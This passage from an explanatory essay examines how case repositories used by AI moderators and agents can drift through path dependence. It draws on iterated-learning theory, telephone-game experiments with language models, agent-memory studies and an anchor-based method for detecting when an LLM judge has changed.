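The same steps give (1 − *p*)*K* for a move from broad to narrow. Once the chain has settled, movement in the two directions must balance. If *x* is the long-run probability of the broad reading, then *x*(1 − *p*)*K* = (1 − *x*)*pK*, so *x* = *p*.

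Since *K* cancels, it affects only how quickly the readings approach the prior. In the example, *K* is about 0.43, so each step removes about 43% of the remaining distance. If each labeller saw three of the predecessor's decisions instead of one, each step would remove only about 12%. The exception is *K* = 0, when no decision could come from both readings. Every labeller can then identify the predecessor's reading with certainty, so the first reading lasts forever.

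Griffiths and Kalish explain the result by noting that the first decision enters the chain once, while the prior affects every step. Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007) confirmed the prediction with human participants who learned mathematical relationships from one another's answers. But a chain can stay close to its starting point if learners get enough evidence. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) proves, for a Bayesian form of linear regression, that a suitable sequence of sample sizes keeps the expected estimate close to the original with high probability.

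### Rereading the policy

The chain above has no founding text. Suppose we add one, a policy that bans "promotion of any kind", and labellers think this wording is twelve times as likely if its writers meant the broad reading as if they did not. The text then raises the probability of the broad reading from 25% to 80%.

If every labeller reads the policy before looking at the previous decision, 80% replaces the prior in the derivation, and the chain ends at 80%. If only the first labeller reads the policy, the chain still ends at 25%, because later labellers learn about the text only through decisions. This supports the practice of the domain-name panels that returned to the policy's wording instead of relying on the latest case.

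Rereading the text brings the chain back to the labellers' interpretation of it, which may differ from what its authors meant. If all the labellers share a misreading, they will return to it however good the first decisions were. The derivation also assumes that all the labellers have the same prior, which is nearly true of copies of one model but not of a bench of judges.

DeepSeek does not fit this theory very well. It had the policy for every decision, so if it behaved like these labellers, a chain of its decisions should return to 55%, its approval rate without precedents. The earlier calculation instead gives an end point near 29% or 34%. The difference arises because correct precedents of either kind made DeepSeek stricter, which would not happen on average if it treated them only as evidence about the policy.

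Griffiths and Kalish also show that the outcome changes if each labeller adopts the more probable reading instead of picking at random. In the advertising example without the text, a labeller who saw a removed post would then always adopt the broad reading, and one who saw a kept post would always adopt the narrow one. The chain would spend half its time on each reading, despite a prior of 75% for the narrow one. If both readings treated half of all posts alike, labellers who saw one of those posts would always choose the narrow reading, and the chain would spend 92% of its time on it. The mix of cases can therefore determine which reading is more common.

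It is unclear whether language models sample their labels or choose them deterministically. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) uses chains of this kind to infer what models expect before they see evidence, a method that works if the models sample. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) examines whether they do, using proportion estimation as a case study.

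### Precedents from several people

A labeller who consults a case repository usually sees decisions by more than one predecessor. Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, shows that when each learner learns from more than one predecessor, the starting point can permanently affect what later learners infer.

In Smith's model, a large population speaks two languages, and each new learner hears three examples, each from a random member of the previous generation. Speakers make mistakes 5% of the time, and learners have a 60% prior for one of the languages. If all three examples came from the same speaker, the share of people speaking the favoured language would settle at 60%. With separate speakers, the favoured language takes over almost completely if it starts with more than about 44.65% of speakers, and the other language takes over if it starts with less.

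This happens because learners exaggerate majorities. A learner who hears two examples of one language and one of the other multiplies the odds of the majority language by 19, even though the examples are only two to one in its favour. The majority therefore grows with each generation. The same could happen in a repository if labellers treated agreement between two of three precedents as near-proof of what the policy means.

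The models in Yao and colleagues' experiments responded much less to examples than Smith's learners do. Three unanimous examples almost settle the matter for one of Smith's learners, whereas switching three recorded decisions moved DeepSeek's approval rate from 17% to 59%. Smith also points out that his learners must settle on one language and do not consider that their examples may come from speakers of different ones. A labeller who knows that moderators disagree could treat a split record as a sign of that disagreement.

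### Telephone games with language models

In most experiments with chains of language models, the models pass on text rather than decisions. An early example is *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024), which gave a model a text with an instruction to rephrase it, take inspiration from it or continue it. A fresh copy of the model then received the result with the same instruction, and so on for 50 steps. The study used six models and 20 starting texts, and ran each combination of model, text and instruction five times, for 1,800 chains.

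The researchers measured each text's toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length. For each combination of model, instruction and property, they fitted a straight line that predicted the final value from the initial one. They then found the value at which the two would be equal, which they call an attractor. The approval calculation uses the same method, with 29% as the attractor.

Every combination had an attractor, and looser instructions made the pull stronger, with models that had to continue a text moving towards the attractor faster than models that had to preserve its meaning. Borderline cases probably resemble the looser task, because the policy leaves the model more room to choose. The label effect was also larger on borderline cases than on clear ones.

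A single step poorly predicted where a chain would end. When the models took inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B's text was less toxic than Llama3-8B's at first, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's was much less toxic. A developer who compares two models on single decisions could similarly choose the one that drifts further. Toxicity usually fell close to zero, so the drift was not always harmful.

These models are old and mostly small, and tone and length differ from fidelity to a rule. Instructions can also affect how stable a chain looks. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) criticizes earlier telephone games for instructing models to pass messages on "as accurately as possible", which may have kept the messages artificially stable. It reruns the game with GPT-3.5, passing 20 texts along chains of 15 agents, with and without that instruction.

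Later designs come closer to what a study of precedent would need. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) ends each chain with human readers to test whether changes in the text affect what people understand and trust. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), agents pass on what they have learned about a task. The researchers already know the task's rules, so they can measure any loss against them.

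*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) studies a loop somewhat like the daily updates of KuaiMod, Kuaishou's moderation model. For ten generations, a model trains on text produced by the previous generation. The researchers restart from the same original model each time, so only the data can carry changes forward. A company that keeps retraining yesterday's model would also carry forward changes in the model itself, and would find it harder to trace where a change began.

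### Agents that learn from their own records

AI agents often store records of their past work and look up similar ones when they get a new task. This is the closest experimental parallel to a growing case repository, although most of the tasks have a correct answer.

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested three agents: one that answered questions about medical records, one that planned routes for a self-driving car and one that identified attacks on a computer network. Each agent began with 100 or 180 stored examples and worked through between 1,200 and 2,392 tasks. The researchers varied what it could add to its stored examples along the way. For the strictest condition, they simulated a human checker by comparing each result with the known answer.

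| What the agent added to its store | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All its work | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Work that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Work that matched the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The percentages are success rates. Agents that stored all their work did worse than agents that stored none, though the difference was negligible for network attacks. The agents tended to copy the stored result when a new task closely resembled an old one, so they repeated their mistakes and then stored them again. Having a language model check the work helped a great deal with medical records, but the driving agent would have done better with its original examples alone.

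Correct records improved all three agents, so feedback from past decisions is not harmful in itself. But a repository of borderline judgments has no answer key. Human reviewers can take its place, though they may disagree about the right judgment in the cases that most need checking.

Other agents rewrite their experience as general lessons instead of keeping the original records. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested GPT-5.4 on nineteen visual puzzles that it could already solve without notes. The model then wrote lessons from the correct solutions and revised them after each puzzle. After repeated passes through the same puzzles, it solved only 54% of them. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle after 50 rounds of revision.

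The agent had the same correct solutions in both conditions, so the loss came from the way it processed them. This is path dependence of a kind, since early lessons shaped later revisions. Zhang and colleagues found that models often dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied and then used the lesson on puzzles it did not fit. The park court's scooter holding was too broad in a similar way.

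Newer models had the same problem. In another test, four models managed their own notes over 400 steps. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 78% to 80% and then fell to 68%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 28% to 40% and then fell to 18%. Claude Sonnet 5 also declined from its peak but finished at 48%, above the 40% it scored without notes.

Agents that could choose between keeping original records and summarising them mostly kept the records, and were about twice as accurate as agents that had to summarise. A repository that stores each case with its facts therefore has an advantage over a guide to "how we usually decide" that a model keeps revising. But storing original cases prevents only the errors introduced by summarising. Later labellers can still copy a wrong decision, as Xiong and colleagues' agents did.

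*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes between an error that affects later behaviour and one that a model writes into a new stored lesson. The distinction matters for repairs because deleting a wrong decision solves the problem only if nobody has used it. If the model has already relied on it in twenty other decisions, those stay in the store, and the moderator needs a record of which precedents the model was given each time to find them. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, propose a framework that checks each change for consistency before saving it, but they have not tested it experimentally.

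### Fixed cases for detecting a changed judge

If the approval rate falls over a year, the judge may have become stricter or customers may have started sending weaker claims, and the rate alone doesn't show which. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) offers a method for separating the two explanations when a language model scores another AI system's output.

Before monitoring starts, people label a fixed set of cases, called anchors. The current judge then scores an anchor at regular intervals alongside its ordinary work. The anchors and their labels never change, so weaker incoming cases cannot affect the gap between the judge's scores and the labels. A lasting change in that gap means the judge has changed.

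Li's statistical test works like a series of bets against the claim that the judge has not changed. The winnings grow if the gap keeps moving in one direction, and the test raises an alarm when they pass a threshold. A team can check after every case while keeping the overall risk of a false alarm within a chosen limit. A common alternative, which repeats an ordinary significance test on the latest results, raised false alarms in 75% of streams where nothing had changed.

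A second test monitors the ordinary cases. If both tests raise an alarm, and the anchor test does so first or soon after the other, the method attributes the alarms to a change in the judge, because such a change makes the alarm on ordinary cases unreliable. The method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs. When Li gave the judge a stricter scoring prompt, the method correctly identified the judge as the source in 110 of 120 runs, and in all 240 runs on a second set of tasks.

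Li's method could be adapted to judges that consult past cases, though Li did not study them. Suppose a model with its original repository agrees with the human labels on 180 of 200 anchors, and a year later agrees on only 160. The developer can run the current model with a saved copy of the original repository. If agreement returns to about 180, the newer precedents caused the decline. If it stays near 160, the model has probably changed.

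The developer would have to keep the anchors out of the repository, or the model could look up the human answers. The set should also include plenty of borderline cases, because recorded decisions hardly affected DeepSeek on many clear ones. Even a good set measures only agreement with the original labellers. If they misread the policy, a model that matches their labels perfectly will repeat their errors. If the policy changes, people have to label the anchors again.

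### Whether a repository would drift more than a court

The best reason to expect less drift from a repository than from a court is that its owner can repeat decisions. A developer can decide an old case again without precedents, reverse the order of the cases, or restore last year's version of the repository, and compare the results. New York's judges could not rerun the boiler case to see what they would have decided if the balance-wheel case had never reached them. Developers can also correct thousands of old labels after a policy change, as the moderators at Xiaohongshu could.

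A stricter option is to stop new decisions from becoming precedents. The system in *Confidently Wrong* (2026) uses a language model to turn legislation into formal rules, which experts test against cases they have written. A conventional program then applies the rules without consulting the model. Its decisions cannot influence one another, and a later change in the model affects them only when someone writes new rules. But a wrong rule might pass the tests by coincidence, and many policies are too vague for this method. For example, it would be hard to write a formal rule for when a missing co-op mode justifies a refund.

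Human review may help less than people expect if it covers only a small share of decisions. If people decided a fifth of the cases in each round and approved half of them, while DeepSeek decided the rest according to the 0.417 line, the approval rate would settle near 36% instead of 29%. Reviewers would have a larger effect if they concentrated on cases the model is likely to use as precedents.

There are two other reasons to expect more drift besides the consistent bias of a single model. In court, the losing side has every reason to point out that a precedent was wrong or does not apply, but an automated refund system may have nobody to do this. The rounds are also much faster. The Supreme Court took fifteen years to get from the good-faith defence in *Pierson* to the different test in *Harlow*, while a repository that replaced its precedents every day could complete the four rounds in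 the table within a week.

A repository that automatically stores one model's decisions seems likely to drift faster than a court, while one with fixed anchors and regular relabelling could well be steadier. Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty. They could start several copies of a repository with different first cases, give them the same requests in different orders, and let each copy store its decisions for fifty rounds. If the copies moved apart, that would be evidence of path dependence. If they all moved in the same direction away from the human labels on a fixed set of anchors, that would be evidence of drift.
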